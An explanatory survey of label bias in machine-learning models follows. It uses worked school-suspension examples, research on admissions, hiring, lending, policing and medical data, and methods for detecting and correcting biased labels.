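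A British system has a more obvious problem with its label. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes how the Department for Work and Pensions wanted to predict fraud but used a label that counted any inaccuracy in a claim, including honest mistakes. Investigators later found that the algorithm made more errors for some groups, with differences by age and disability. If disabled claimants make more honest mistakes, perhaps because they have to fill in longer forms, the label would exaggerate fraud among them. But the model's unequal errors could have other causes. To show label bias, someone would have to separate honest mistakes from fraud and compare how often each group makes honest mistakes.

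## What does a model learn from biased labels?

When a hospital, court or school trains a model on a biased record, the bias can affect people who were never in that record. The model fits the labels, including any part of them that comes from group membership. Deleting race or sex from the data often does not prevent this.

### How one proxy feature carries the bias

In case 1 of the earlier examples, 20% of the pupils in both groups misbehave, but schools suspend 8% of group 0 and 12% of group 1. If race is the only feature, the best-fitting model predicts 8% for every pupil in group 0 and 12% for every pupil in group 1, although they are all equally likely to misbehave.

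If the district deletes race and nothing else in the data is related to it, the model can only predict the average, 10%, for everyone. But suppose the data also show whether a pupil lives in the north or the south of the district. Where pupils live affects neither their conduct nor how schools respond to it, but most of group 1 lives in the south.

| | South | North |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils in group 1 | 800 | 200 |
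| Pupils in group 0 | 200 | 800 |
| Pupils who misbehave | 20% | 20% |
| Suspensions | 800 × 12% + 200 × 8% = 112 | 200 × 12% + 800 × 8% = 88 |
| Model's prediction | 11.2% | 8.8% |

Suppose training starts with a rule that predicts a 10% chance of suspension for every pupil, or 100 suspensions in each area. The record has 112 in the south and 88 in the north, so the algorithm raises the southern prediction and lowers the northern one until both match the record. The original rule gave equally well-behaved pupils the same prediction, but training replaces it because it fits the record less well.

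The average prediction is now 10.7% for group 1 and 9.3% for group 0. Race is not an input to the model, yet its predictions reproduce 1.4 points of the four-point gap. If 95% of group 1 and 5% of group 0 lived in the south, the predictions would reproduce 3.2 points.

Some of the harm also shifts to other people. A southern pupil in group 0 gets a higher score than a northern pupil in group 1, though schools are more lenient towards the southern pupil.

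Real datasets contain many such features. Sharma (2026), who works for the lender Upstart, writes in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that ZIP codes, surnames and occupations can all reveal a protected attribute in lending. Sharma argues that developers should check a feature's most revealing value as well as its overall correlation with the group. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 pupils in group 1 belong to a club that has no members from group 0. A model with only this feature predicts 12% for the club's members and 9.9% for everyone else. The groups' average predictions differ by a tenth of a percentage point, but those 50 pupils get the same score as if the model had been given their race.

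Decisions can magnify a small gap in scores. If the district sends the higher-scoring half of its pupils to a behaviour programme, it sends every pupil in the south, including 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. Ashurst and colleagues show that this can happen even with fair labels. In their example, 51% of mathematicians and 49% of statisticians pass a hiring test, and 80% of the men but only 20% of the women are mathematicians, so men's pass rate is 1.2 percentage points higher than women's. A model that must predict "pass" or "fail" makes the fewest mistakes by passing every mathematician and failing every statistician, which widens the gap from 1.2 points to 60. A model that outputs probabilities would keep the gap at 1.2 points.

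### How much bias does a model inherit?

Isley and colleagues derived a formula for this and tested it on the 1,112 master's applications, where they had raised men's scores by b points on average and lowered women's by the same amount. They turned each applicant's résumé, essays, letters and transcripts into text embeddings, which represent a document as a list of numbers, and trained a model to predict the biased scores. They left out gender and other explicit demographic features.

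The embeddings encoded gender anyway. A second model predicted gender from them with an AUC of 99.6%. This means that, given a random man and a random woman, the model rates the man as more likely to be male 99.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

To see how the bias gets through, let π be the probability that an application with certain features comes from a man. The average bonus hidden in its label is b if the applicant is a man and −b if she is a woman, so the expected bonus is

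b × π − b × (1 − π) = b × (2π − 1).

A model that fits the labels well adds this amount to its prediction. If someone rewrites a woman's application so that it appears to come from a man, π rises by some amount Δ and the prediction rises by 2b × Δ. The model's total bias is therefore

baseline bias + 2b × Δ,

where 2b is the label bias, Δ is how far the features reveal gender, and the baseline is whatever bias the model would have with unbiased labels. The same arithmetic works for the school district. Changing a pupil's address from north to south raises the probability of belonging to group 1 from 20% to 80%, so the prediction should rise by 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 points, and it does, from 8.8% to 11.2%.

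For the applications, Δ was 0.91 on average, so the model inherited 91% of the label bias. At the largest setting, b = 2.5, this is about 4.6 points on a scale from 4 to 20. The measured bias broadly followed the formula as b increased. If the programme had admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predictions at b = 2.5, the share of women would have fallen to almost zero. The average true score of those admitted would also have fallen, because less qualified men would have replaced better qualified women.

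Gender was almost as easy to predict from a different model's embeddings (AUC 98.2%), but rewriting an application changed the apparent gender less (Δ = 0.67). The model trained on these embeddings inherited correspondingly less bias. So a high AUC shows that a model can inherit bias, but Δ is the better guide to how much.

Replacing names, pronouns and other gendered words with neutral ones removed only some of the gender information, and a model could still predict gender with an AUC of 81.3%. The team's remedy, which builds the features from admissions criteria, leaves much less gender information for a model to use.

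The formula assumes that the bias in the labels depends only on gender. Real reviewers might be harsher on women in some subjects than in others, which would make the formula only approximate. The team also added the bias themselves, and all the applications came from a single programme. But they found the same pattern when they biased the labels by race instead, and the reasoning behind the formula isn't specific to admissions.

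### Bias from missing features

With the original scores as labels, the model rated the male version of an application 0.64 ± 0.56 points lower than the female version, so the baseline in the formula was not zero. Isley and colleagues treated those scores as the truth, so label bias can't explain this difference within their experiment.

They suggest that the embeddings missed something relevant to admission that is more common among women. Suppose public service adds two points to an applicant's score, and 60% of women and 20% of men have done some. If the features reveal gender but not public service, the model predicts most accurately by adding 60% × 2 = 1.2 points for women and 20% × 2 = 0.4 points for men. Changing the name on an application from a woman's to a man's then lowers the predicted score by 0.8 points, although every label is correct. If the features also included public service,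 using gender would not make the predictions more accurate.

The team's other results support this explanation. Models with a broader set of features, including details of applicants' past academic performance, had almost no bias. Statisticians call the problem omitted variable bias.

A mismeasured feature can have a similar effect. In an example from Ashurst and colleagues, half the men and half the women on a music course have high aptitude, and the final test is fair. The model predicts the final result from an initial test, which all the high-aptitude men pass but only 90% of the high-aptitude women do. Men and women are equally likely to pass the final test, yet the model's average prediction is four points higher for men. Adding gender as an input removes this gap, because the model can then correct for the initial test's bias. For a woman who failed the initial test, the predicted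 chance of passing the final one rises from 10% to 14%.

In case 1, giving the model each pupil's race as an input would have the opposite effect and widen the gap from 1.4 points to 4. So whether deleting a protected attribute helps depends partly on whether the labels are biased, which the developer often doesn't know.

### Was Amazon's hiring tool trained on biased labels?

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes a tool that Amazon began developing in 2014 to rate job candidates from one to five stars. The company's engineers built 500 models that looked for some 50,000 terms in past applicants' résumés. By 2015, Amazon had realized that the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The tool penalized the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's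 colleges. It also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon made the programs neutral to particular terms, but they could still have used other proxies for gender, and the company had disbanded the team by early 2017.

The usual explanation is that Amazon had favoured men in the past and the models learned to do the same. Isley and colleagues point out that missing features could have produced the same penalties. If some job-relevant experience was more common among male applicants and the models had no data on it, the word "women's" could have been a proxy for lacking that experience, even if recruiters had judged every past applicant fairly.

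Dastin mentions that most of the résumés came from men. That imbalance alone would not explain the penalty if the models were predicting who got hired. If Amazon had hired 10% of 900 men and 10% of 100 women, the word "women's" would not help predict whether an applicant was hired. The imbalance would matter if the models scored résumés by how closely they resembled earlier ones, but Dastin does not say what labels they learned from.

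The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random. This suggests that the models had little useful information about ability, which fits the missing-features explanation, though poor labels could have had the same effect. The public evidence isn't enough to determine the cause. Someone with access to the data could add the missing information and see whether the penalty shrank.

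### Which faults in the data do most harm?

Ceccon and colleagues compared the effects of label bias, underrepresentation and proxy features on seven datasets. They simulated label bias by flipping the disadvantaged group's positive labels, and underrepresentation by removing some or all of that group from the training data. They left the test data unaltered.

The table shows the equal opportunity gap, which is how much more often the model identifies actual positives in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged group. The AUC measures how well the other features predict the protected attribute.

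| Dataset and protected attribute | AUC for the attribute | Gap with original data | Gap with the group removed | Gap with all its positive labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, sex | 99.8% | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Adult (income), marital status | 98.9% | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Crime (local crime rates), race | 98.5% | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Adult (income), sex | 93.5% | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
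| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions), skin type | 89.5% | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| German (credit), age | 79.4% | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Compas (reoffending), race | 69.4% | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Folktables (employment), race | 68.2% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Removing a whole group from the training data usually changed the gap very little, and in four of the eight rows it made the gap smaller. Flipping the group's labels had a much larger effect, and it did the most harm when other features strongly predicted who belonged to the group.

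Datasets differ in many ways besides their proxies, so this comparison alone would be weak evidence. But the team also removed the features most closely related to the protected attribute from a single dataset, one at a time. Flipping labels widened the gap less as the proxies became weaker.

Biased labels can still do harm when the proxies for group membership are weak. In the Folktables, Compas and German datasets, flipping the disadvantaged group's labels also made the model miss more actual positives in the advantaged group. The features only weakly distinguished the two groups, so the model lowered its predictions for both. The school model without any proxy likewise predicted a 10% chance of misbehaviour for everyone, half the true rate.

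These results don't show that it is safe to leave people out of a dataset, and Ceccon and colleagues warn against using them to justify this. A model can do without a group's data only if what it learns from other people also holds for that group. The test data were also "unbiased" only in the sense that the team had not altered them, so any bias in the original labels was still there.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

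When a model performs badly for one group, collecting more data on that group will bring the model closer to the biased record if the new labels come from the same biased source. With 1,000 pupils in each half of the school district, the difference of 2.4 points between south and north has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so chance could easily hide it. With 100,000 pupils in each half, the standard error is about 0.13 points, and the model will almost certainly learn the difference.

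Ceccon and colleagues tested whether a group with a fifth of its positive labels wrong is better off in the training data or left out of it. The gap was smaller in six of eight comparisons when they left the group out, but most of these differences were well within the variation between repeated runs. The clearest difference was for marital status in the Adult data, where leaving out unmarried people reduced the gap by 0.13.

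Li and colleagues studied methods that choose which cases to label next, some of which are designed to make a model fairer. They used the Adult data and assumed that the true label was what people deserved to earn. To simulate the true labels, they changed randomly chosen women's labels from low to high income until the same share of men and women had high-income labels. They trained models on the original labels, starting with ten people and adding as many as 200 more.

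Under one of the fairness methods, the model was less accurate for women than for men when measured against the simulated truth, and this gap grew as labels accumulated. The gap shrank when measured against the recorded labels. The recorded labels also made men look like the disadvantaged group, so a method that targets the group with worse results would have collected more data on men.

The simulation probably exaggerates the problem. Because Li and colleagues chose the women at random, no feature could identify them, and a model trained on the true labels would also have made many mistakes about women. But they found a similar pattern in 1,471 tweets with real annotations. For each tweet, they deliberately used the most biased annotator available, so this was a worst case too.

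Adding a feature can also make predictions of the truth worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that this can happen if, among people who are otherwise alike, the feature is positively related to the recorded label and negatively related to the true one, or the reverse. Using a synthetic version of the health data from Obermeyer and colleagues, they compared two models that predicted future medical costs, which were the wrong target. One model used only patients' current health. The other also used past costs and demographic details, which helped it to predict future costs. For any number of places on the care programme, the model with less information selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients.

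### Explanations of a biased model

Developers often check a model with tools that show which features matter most to its predictions. Some common tools use Shapley values, which divide the difference between a person's score and the average score among the features. In the school example, a southern pupil's score is 11.2% and the average is 10%, so the tool would attribute the extra 1.2 percentage points to living in the south. This describes the model correctly, but a head teacher who takes the score as a prediction of conduct might conclude that something about the south makes children misbehave, and send counsellors there to look for it. The real cause is how schools punish group 1, which is not among the features.

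Akintande, Bigdeli and Feragen (2025), in *Medicine After Death*, tested such tools on the COMPAS data, which have two real sets of labels, one known to be highly biased and the other a widely accepted proxy for the truth. The tools highlighted different features depending on which labels the model had learned from, so someone with only the biased labels could misidentify what drives the outcome. They also found that biased labels led to the wrong diagnosis of the model's unfairness and the wrong correction. Because even the better labels are a proxy, the experiment can't establish that either explanation is right about crime.

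Feature rankings also change for reasons other than label bias. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) report that rankings shift when developers constrain a model to be fairer. A change in the ranking alone is therefore not a sign of biased labels.

Explanations can also mislead the people a model scores. If a defendant asks how to get a lower risk score, a tool might point to their number of past arrests. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that racial profiling affects arrests, so a person can't necessarily change this number by behaving differently. Nor can a pupil whose risk score is high because of where they live necessarily change that by behaving differently.

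## How can label bias be detected?

In the earlier examples, unequal punishment (case 1) and unequal conduct (case 2) lead to the same suspension rates, 8% in group 0 and 12% in group 1. Statisticians would call the amount of label bias in such records unidentified, meaning that different amounts could produce the same data. Jiang and Nachum note that the true labels are difficult to learn without further assumptions about how the recorded labels relate to them.

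### How far the records alone can go

Features such as teachers' ratings can narrow the possibilities. When Favier and colleagues check whether two groups could have equal base rates, they in effect work out a range for each group, on their usual assumptions about flips. Let p be a group's recorded rate, and let m and M be the lowest and highest recorded rates among its members with different features. At most a share m of true negatives can have become positive, and at most a share 1 − M of true positives can have become negative. The group's base rate therefore lies between

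(p − m) / (1 − m) and p / M.

Suppose teachers' ratings divide each group into pupils whom schools never suspend and pupils whom they suspend 40% of the time in group 0 and 60% of the time in group 1. The base rate is then between 8% and 20% in group 0 (8% ÷ 0.4) and between 12% and 20% in group 1 (12% ÷ 0.6). Both groups could have a base rate of 20%, as in case 1, or every label could be right, with base rates of 8% and 12%. If the ratings did not help to predict suspension at all, p, m and M would be equal, and each base rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

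When the ranges overlap, as they do here, the records alone can't answer the question, and the analyst needs information or assumptions from elsewhere. For instance, same-incident comparisons use the fact that two pupils took part in the same event. The table lists other options.

| Method | What it adds to the records | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Audit study | Decisions on cases that differ only in the signal of group | The signal changes nothing else relevant, and the tested decisions resemble those in the dataset |
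| Hiding the group | New labels for the same cases | The remaining material describes the case fairly and does not reveal the group |
| Second measurement | A better measure of the true label for some people | Its errors are small and do not depend on group |
| Search for suspicious labels | A model's confident disagreements with the labels | Enough labels are right for the model to learn the correct pattern |
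| Outcome test | What happened after each positive decision | Decision-makers pick the likeliest cases first, and risk varies in a similar way in each group |
| Sensitivity analysis | A limit on how large the bias could be | The limit is realistic |

### Audit studies

An audit study gives decision-makers otherwise similar cases that differ in a signal of group membership, and compares their decisions. Because the researcher assigns the signal at random, differences in conduct or qualifications can't explain the result, even though nobody has measured the true label. The study also avoids much of the objection that nobody can vary race itself, because it varies only the signal.

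*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an audit study of age discrimination in which Neumark, Burn and Button sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. The jobs were in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security. The applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old and had comparable skills and experience. Sariola and colleagues combined the two older groups. Employers called back 19% of younger applicants (2,505 of 13,401) and 14% of older ones (3,587 of 25,532).

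If someone uses callbacks as a label for suitable candidates, this gap of about five percentage points is label bias. The experiment doesn't show which rate is right. Employers may call back too few older applicants, too many younger ones, or both, so the flip rates remain unknown.

An audit study also measures only the decisions it tests. A company can't run the experiment on the recruiters who produced its records ten years ago, and callbacks come before interviews and offers, where the bias may be larger or smaller. Age is harder to test because a 65-year-old would normally have a longer work history than a 30-year-old. An employer who sees ten years of work on both résumés may wonder what the older applicant did the rest of the time, but if the histories differ, the résumés no longer differ only in age. Researchers can check how much the histories matter by giving some older applicants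 short ones and others long ones. If the callback gap changes a lot, part of it comes from the histories.

### A classifier that only looked fair

Sariola and colleagues then trained models to predict the callbacks, as a company might do to automate its first round of selection. They measured fairness by subtracting the false positive rate for older applicants from the rate for younger ones. A false positive is an applicant whom the model recommends despite a "no callback" label. A positive difference means that the model recommends a larger share of the younger applicants with that label than of the older ones.

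They use an invented example to show how biased test labels distort this gap. The label is "no callback" for 100 younger and 100 older applicants, and the model recommends 30 of the younger applicants and 20 of the older ones. Suppose someone then corrects the labels, finding that 20 other younger applicants got callbacks they should not have, and that 20 of the older applicants without callbacks should have got them. The model had recommended 15 applicants in each of these groups of 20.

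| | Applicants whose label is "no callback" | Of these, how many the model recommends | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, biased labels | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Older, biased labels | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Younger, corrected labels | 120 | 45 | 37.5% |
| Older, corrected labels | 80 | 5 | 6.25% |

The gap rises from 10 points to 31.25, although the model's recommendations have not changed. The size of the change depends on how many of the mislabeled applicants the model had recommended. If it had recommended none of the 40, both rates would be 25% after the correction (30/120 and 20/80), leaving no gap. So biased test labels can exaggerate unfairness as well as hide it.

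To correct the real labels, the team had to estimate which callbacks depended on age. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict callbacks from age and the rest of the résumé. For each résumé, they compared the predicted chance of a callback if the applicant were younger with the chance if the applicant were older. They then changed labels in pairs, turning one younger applicant's callback into a rejection and one older applicant's rejection into a callback, until both groups had the same callback rate. On the full dataset, this would take about 408 changes in each group and bring both rates to 15.6%.

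The aim is to change the labels that age most likely determined. Among younger applicants with callbacks, the algorithm picks those with the largest estimated advantage from being young. Among rejected older applicants, the published version picks those for whom this advantage is smallest. This seems to contradict the aim and may be a misprint.

The team also tested the common shortcut of randomly deleting rejected older applicants from the training data until the callback rates match. In every test, the model recommended the top 16% of applicants. The table shows the results for the random forest.

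| Training data | Test labels | Gap in false positive rates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.8 |
| Shortcut | Original | −3.1 |
| Shortcut | Repaired | 4.2 |
| Repaired | Repaired | 1.7 |

The shortcut seemed to have overcorrected when the model was tested on the original labels, leaving a small bias in favour of older applicants, but the model still favoured younger ones on the repaired labels. A neural network trained with the same shortcut had a gap of 9.5 points on the repaired labels, which the team reports as a disparity of about 10 points. Repairing the training labels as well cut the random forest's gap by 60%, from 4.2 points to 1.7, and lowered its AUC by about one point.

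The gaps measured on the original and repaired labels differed more when the data contained more bias. The team removed older applicants with callbacks until the callback gap was about 10 points. The random forest trained with the shortcut then had a gap of −3.8 points on the original test labels and 13.3 on the repaired ones. In another test, they made Spanish, a skill associated with more callbacks, much more common among younger applicants (90%) than older ones (10%). The neural network's gap was −11 points on the original labels and 27 on the repaired ones.

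The audit study firmly establishes the five-point gap in callbacks. The 10-point figure is less secure because it depends on which individual labels the team changed. Sariola and colleagues concede that nobody knows how good the applicants really were. The résumés also predict callbacks poorly (the random forest's AUC was 0.576, only a little better than guessing), so the estimates for individuals must be rough. The team also used a random forest to choose which labels to change, so many of those labels may belong to applicants the models recommended. The invented example shows how such an overlap widens the gap. A simpler check, which needs no repaired labels, is to compare the share of each age group that the model recommends, since the younger and older applicants had comparable qualifications by design.

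### Hiding the group from the labeller

Researchers can also have people label the same cases without knowing the group. A school district could remove the names from a sample of referrals, then ask some administrators to decide on the originals and others on the edited versions. If the gap between groups in recommended suspensions is 12 points with names and 4 points without, the names account for 8 points. The other 4 could come from differences in conduct or in how teachers described it. Comparing the decisions on the edited referrals only with the district's past decisions would be less informative, because the new administrators may be stricter or more lenient in general.

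Sometimes circumstances hide a person's group from the decision-maker. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) mentions research by Grogger and Ridgeway that used police stops at night as a benchmark, because a "veil of darkness" conceals drivers' race. If Black drivers make up a larger share of stops in daylight than in the dark, race may be affecting whom police stop. But the mix of drivers may differ at night, and street lights may let officers see some drivers' race.

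Hiding the group fails when the remaining material still reveals it. A developer can check for this by training a model to predict the group from the edited files. When Isley and colleagues replaced the gendered words in applications, a model could still predict gender fairly well. Dialect is even harder to hide because it is part of the message. Hiding the group also does not detect bias that entered earlier, for instance if teachers call the same shove "violent" for one group and "rough" for another.

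### A second measurement

Label bias is easiest to see when researchers measure the true label again, more accurately. This is expensive, so they often do it only for a sample. Suppose trained observers watch 1,000 randomly chosen pupils in each group. In case 1, they would find 200 misbehaving pupils in each group, and schools would have suspended 80 of them in group 0 and 120 in group 1. In case 2, they would find 200 misbehaving pupils in group 0 and 300 in group 1, and schools would have suspended 40% of them in each group. School records would show 80 and 120 suspensions in both cases, but the observers' counts would distinguish them.

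An audit can miss label bias if it covers only the people who were tested. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) analyses datasets in which doctors decide who gets a test and everyone else counts as healthy. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients in each group are ill, and doctors test 60% of the ill patients in one group and 40% in the other. Even if the test is perfect, the dataset will show 120 ill patients in the first group and 80 in the second. An audit of tested patients would find no errors, because their labels are all correct. Unequal testing rates are a warning sign, and testing a random sample of the untested patients would reveal missed cases.

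Observers' errors can make schools look biased even when the errors are equally common in both groups. In case 2, suppose observers wrongly report 10% of the well-behaved pupils in each group. They would then report 280 pupils in group 0 and 370 in group 1, of whom schools had suspended 80 (29%) and 120 (32%). Schools treat both groups alike, but they appear slightly harsher on group 1. The false reports lower group 0's percentage more because fewer of its pupils actually misbehave. If two observers watching the same pupils often disagree, a gap of three or four points is weak evidence of bias.

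### Testing one proxy against another

Datasets often contain several proxy labels but not the true label. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) distinguishes proxies by whether they are effects or causes of the true label in the causal graph. Suspension, for example, is an effect of misbehaviour. A proxy of this kind is unbiased if it does not depend on group among people with the same true label. Other proxies are causes of the true label, such as first-year grades when a university uses them to stand for eventual graduation. The grades are an unbiased proxy if graduation does not depend on group among students with the same grades.

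Nobody can check either condition directly without Y, so Mhasawade and colleagues use a second proxy that they have reason to consider unbiased. An analyst first trains the best possible model to predict the suspect proxy, using group as an input. If the model is good enough, people with the same score have the same average value of that proxy in every group. If the second proxy still differs by group among people with the same score, the suspect proxy is biased.

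They tried this on the synthetic version of the health data from Obermeyer and colleagues, with medical spending as the suspect proxy and the number of chronic conditions as the unbiased one. They first trained a model without race. At the 55th percentile of predicted risk, white patients had higher spending and Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race as an input closed the spending gap but widened the gap in chronic conditions. A developer who looked only at spending would have thought the model had become fairer. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* proves that making scores equally well calibrated across groups on biased labels necessarily leaves them miscalibrated on the true labels.

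The test can miss bias if the second proxy is noisy. In a simulation of 10,000 people, Mhasawade and colleagues found a smaller gap with the noisier of two unbiased proxies. The test can also fail if both proxies share a bias, as spending and diagnosed conditions may when one group has poorer access to doctors. If the groups differ on one proxy but not the other, the difference alone does not show which proxy is biased. Mhasawade and colleagues leave open how to identify a biased proxy when no unbiased one is available.

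### Labels that are drawn outlines

In image segmentation, an annotator traces the outline of something, such as a tumour, which labels every pixel as inside or outside. The outlines may be systematically too tight or too loose for one group. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* tests a way to find such errors without any correct outlines. The team trains a model on some of the images and uses it to predict the outlines in the rest. A pixel is suspicious if the model's prediction is confident and differs from the annotator's label. For each group, the team then compares the number of suspicious pixels relative to the outlined area, and whether the annotators seem to have included too much or too little.

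In a collection of 30,000 face photographs, the team shrank the outlines for some of the women. The rate of suspicious pixels for women rose from 3.1% with no outlines altered to 15.0% with half altered, while the rate for men stayed around 3%. The method also correctly detected that the women's outlines were too small. When the team altered all the women's outlines, this signal weakened, because the model can learn a consistent error as if it were correct.

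Ordinary accuracy metrics were more misleading. As the team raised the share of altered outlines from 50% to 75%, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 11.4 points to 10.0 when measured against the altered outlines, but rose from 5.5 points to 17.0 when measured against the original ones.

The team also examined 2,394 images of skin lesions. Before they altered any labels, the rate of suspicious pixels was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin. Annotators may have outlined lesions on darker skin less accurately, or the model may have been worse at detecting those lesions. The method can't separate the two explanations, but checking a small set of images against verified outlines could.

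### Outcome tests

Some decisions have later results that show whether they were right, such as whether a police search found contraband or a borrower repaid a loan. The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing these success rates across groups. If Black borrowers repay more often than white ones, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally reliable Black applicants. Someone who wanted to use "approved for a loan" as a label for creditworthiness could test the label this way without knowing everything the bank knew.

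This test has a known flaw called infra-marginality. Discrimination concerns the threshold that people have to meet, but the success rate is an average over everyone above it. In an example from Simoiu and colleagues, each white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and each Black driver has either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, so searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50%. By this test, officers appear to search Black drivers on weaker evidence, although the threshold is the same for both groups.

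In another of their examples, police search 71% of red drivers and find contraband in 39% of those searches. For blue drivers, the figures are 64% and 44%. These figures fit a bar of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, which would discriminate against red drivers. If guilty and innocent drivers are easier to tell apart in the blue group, the figures also fit bars of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, which would discriminate against blue drivers.

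Simoiu and colleagues therefore estimated the bars and the spread of risk together, using 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest police departments in North Carolina. They found that the simple outcome test gives misleading results in practice. However, Gaebler and Goel (2024) point out in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* that these estimates depend on the assumed shape of the risk distributions, which the data alone can't determine.

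Gaebler and Goel propose a test that requires two signs of discrimination. In lending, they conclude that a bank discriminates against a group only if the group gets fewer loans and its borrowers also repay more often. If the bank held both groups to the same standard, a group that was less creditworthy overall should have borrowers who repay less often, and a group that was more creditworthy should get more loans. Fewer loans and higher repayment together therefore imply that the bank held the group to a higher standard.

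This reasoning assumes that, as the chance of repayment rises, the group's share of applicants with that chance either only rises or only falls. Gaebler and Goel found this to be roughly true in data on loans, law students, defendants and police stops. They then applied their test to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people. But the test can fail. In the example of the red and blue drivers, if the blue group has the lower bar, the assumption is false and both signs point the wrong way. Researchers can check the assumption by plotting the group's share at each level of risk, but the check is reliable only if their estimates of risk are accurate.

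An outcome test would not detect the bias in case 1, where every suspended pupil misbehaved. The test assumes that decision-makers pick the most likely cases first, but these schools overlook more of group 0's misbehaviour.

### Sensitivity analysis

Without better information, an analyst can still ask how much label bias it would take to change a conclusion. If schools never suspend well-behaved pupils, then

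ratio of suspension rates = ratio of misbehaviour rates × ratio of punishment rates.

In cases 1 and 2, the suspension rate in group 1 is 1.5 times that in group 0. If misbehaviour is equally common in both groups, schools must suspend misbehaving pupils in group 1 at 1.5 times the rate for those in group 0. If other evidence suggested that this second ratio was at most 1.2, misbehaviour would have to be at least 1.25 times as common in group 1 as in group 0.

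Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, applied this idea to COMPAS, with arrest as the recorded label and reoffending as the true one. For simplicity, they assumed that arrests capture all reoffending by Black defendants but miss some by white defendants. Let α be the share of white defendants who reoffend without an arrest. COMPAS had passed a test of calibration by race, but it might fail if α were 4%, depending on who the unarrested reoffenders were, and it would fail at about 7% whoever they were. A tool that the team built from Pennsylvania sentencing data had failed the test, but it could pass if α were 3%.

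Given the arrest rates described earlier, the assumption that only white reoffenders escape arrest fits drug offences better than violent ones. The team also explains how to do the analysis without this assumption.

When α is large, the bounds can become too wide to be useful. Suppose police later arrest 40 of 100 defendants, and a tool had rated 14 of the other 60 as high risk, a false positive rate of 23%. If 12 of those 60 reoffended without being arrested, the true rate could be anywhere from 2/48, or 4%, if the tool had rated all 12 as high risk, to 14/48, or 29%, if it had rated none of them as high risk. For white defendants, COMPAS had an AUC of about 0.69. If α were 12%, which would make reoffending equally common in both races, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84.

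Fogliato and colleagues also used this scenario to examine a common defence of COMPAS, that its error rates differ by race only because rearrest rates do. If reoffending rates were equal, the error rates would differ even more under most assumptions about who reoffended without being rearrested.

In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) automated this kind of analysis. The analyst draws a causal graph and sets a limit on the share of wrong labels, and a program then searches for the lowest and highest values of a fairness metric that fit the data. Across 14 standard datasets, they found that even small amounts of bias could make a metric uninformative. In the Adult census data, with up to 5% of labels wrong and up to 5% of the population missing, the true departure from equalized odds could be as large as the metric allows. Demographic parity, which does not use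 the label, was the most robust metric.

Extra assumptions narrow the bounds but can create false confidence. In the COMPAS data, Fawkes and colleagues assumed that the chance of missing a reoffence does not depend on the defendant's features. The range for the false negative rate then shrank to a single number, although the data had not changed. They recommend always running the analysis with few assumptions first. If adding another assumption makes the range much narrower, the conclusion depends on that assumption, and the analyst has to judge whether it is realistic.

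## Can label bias be corrected?

If a school district knows how its schools treat each group, it can correct the suspension rates with one division per group. In case 1 of the earlier examples, schools suspend 8% of group 0 and 12% of group 1, which is 40% of the misbehaving pupils in group 0 and 60% of those in group 1. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

group 0: 8% ÷ 40% = 20%

group 1: 12% ÷ 60% = 20%,

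the true rate of misbehaviour in both groups. Case 2 has the same records, but there schools suspend 40% of misbehaving pupils in both groups. A district that wrongly assumed the rates from case 1 would again get 20% for both groups, although the truth for group 1 is 30%. The correction would make matters worse in one respect, because the original record at least showed correctly that misbehaviour was one and a half times as common in group 1.

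Better labels avoid label bias. For example, Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model to predict chronic conditions instead of medical costs. If better labels are too expensive to collect for everyone, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting them for a small group. Even a sample too small for training can show which features help predict the true outcome.

Sometimes a better label exists only for people who passed an earlier selection. Isley and colleagues repeated their admissions experiment with students' first-year grades in quantitative courses, which they consider much less prone to bias than admissions scores. But only enrolled students have these grades, so the grades provide no direct information about rejected applicants.

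### Reweighting

Reweighting changes how much each case counts in training and leaves the labels as they are. Doubling a case's weight has the same effect as including it twice. Jiang and Nachum model a labeller who is biased but tries to be accurate, and they prove that, under this model, training on suitably weighted data is equivalent to training on the unobserved true labels. The method works with almost any learning algorithm, and it did better than standard approaches in their tests.

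In that model, bias can multiply each group's odds of a positive label by a constant. If bias halves a group's odds, doubling the weight of that group's positive labels exactly reverses the effect.

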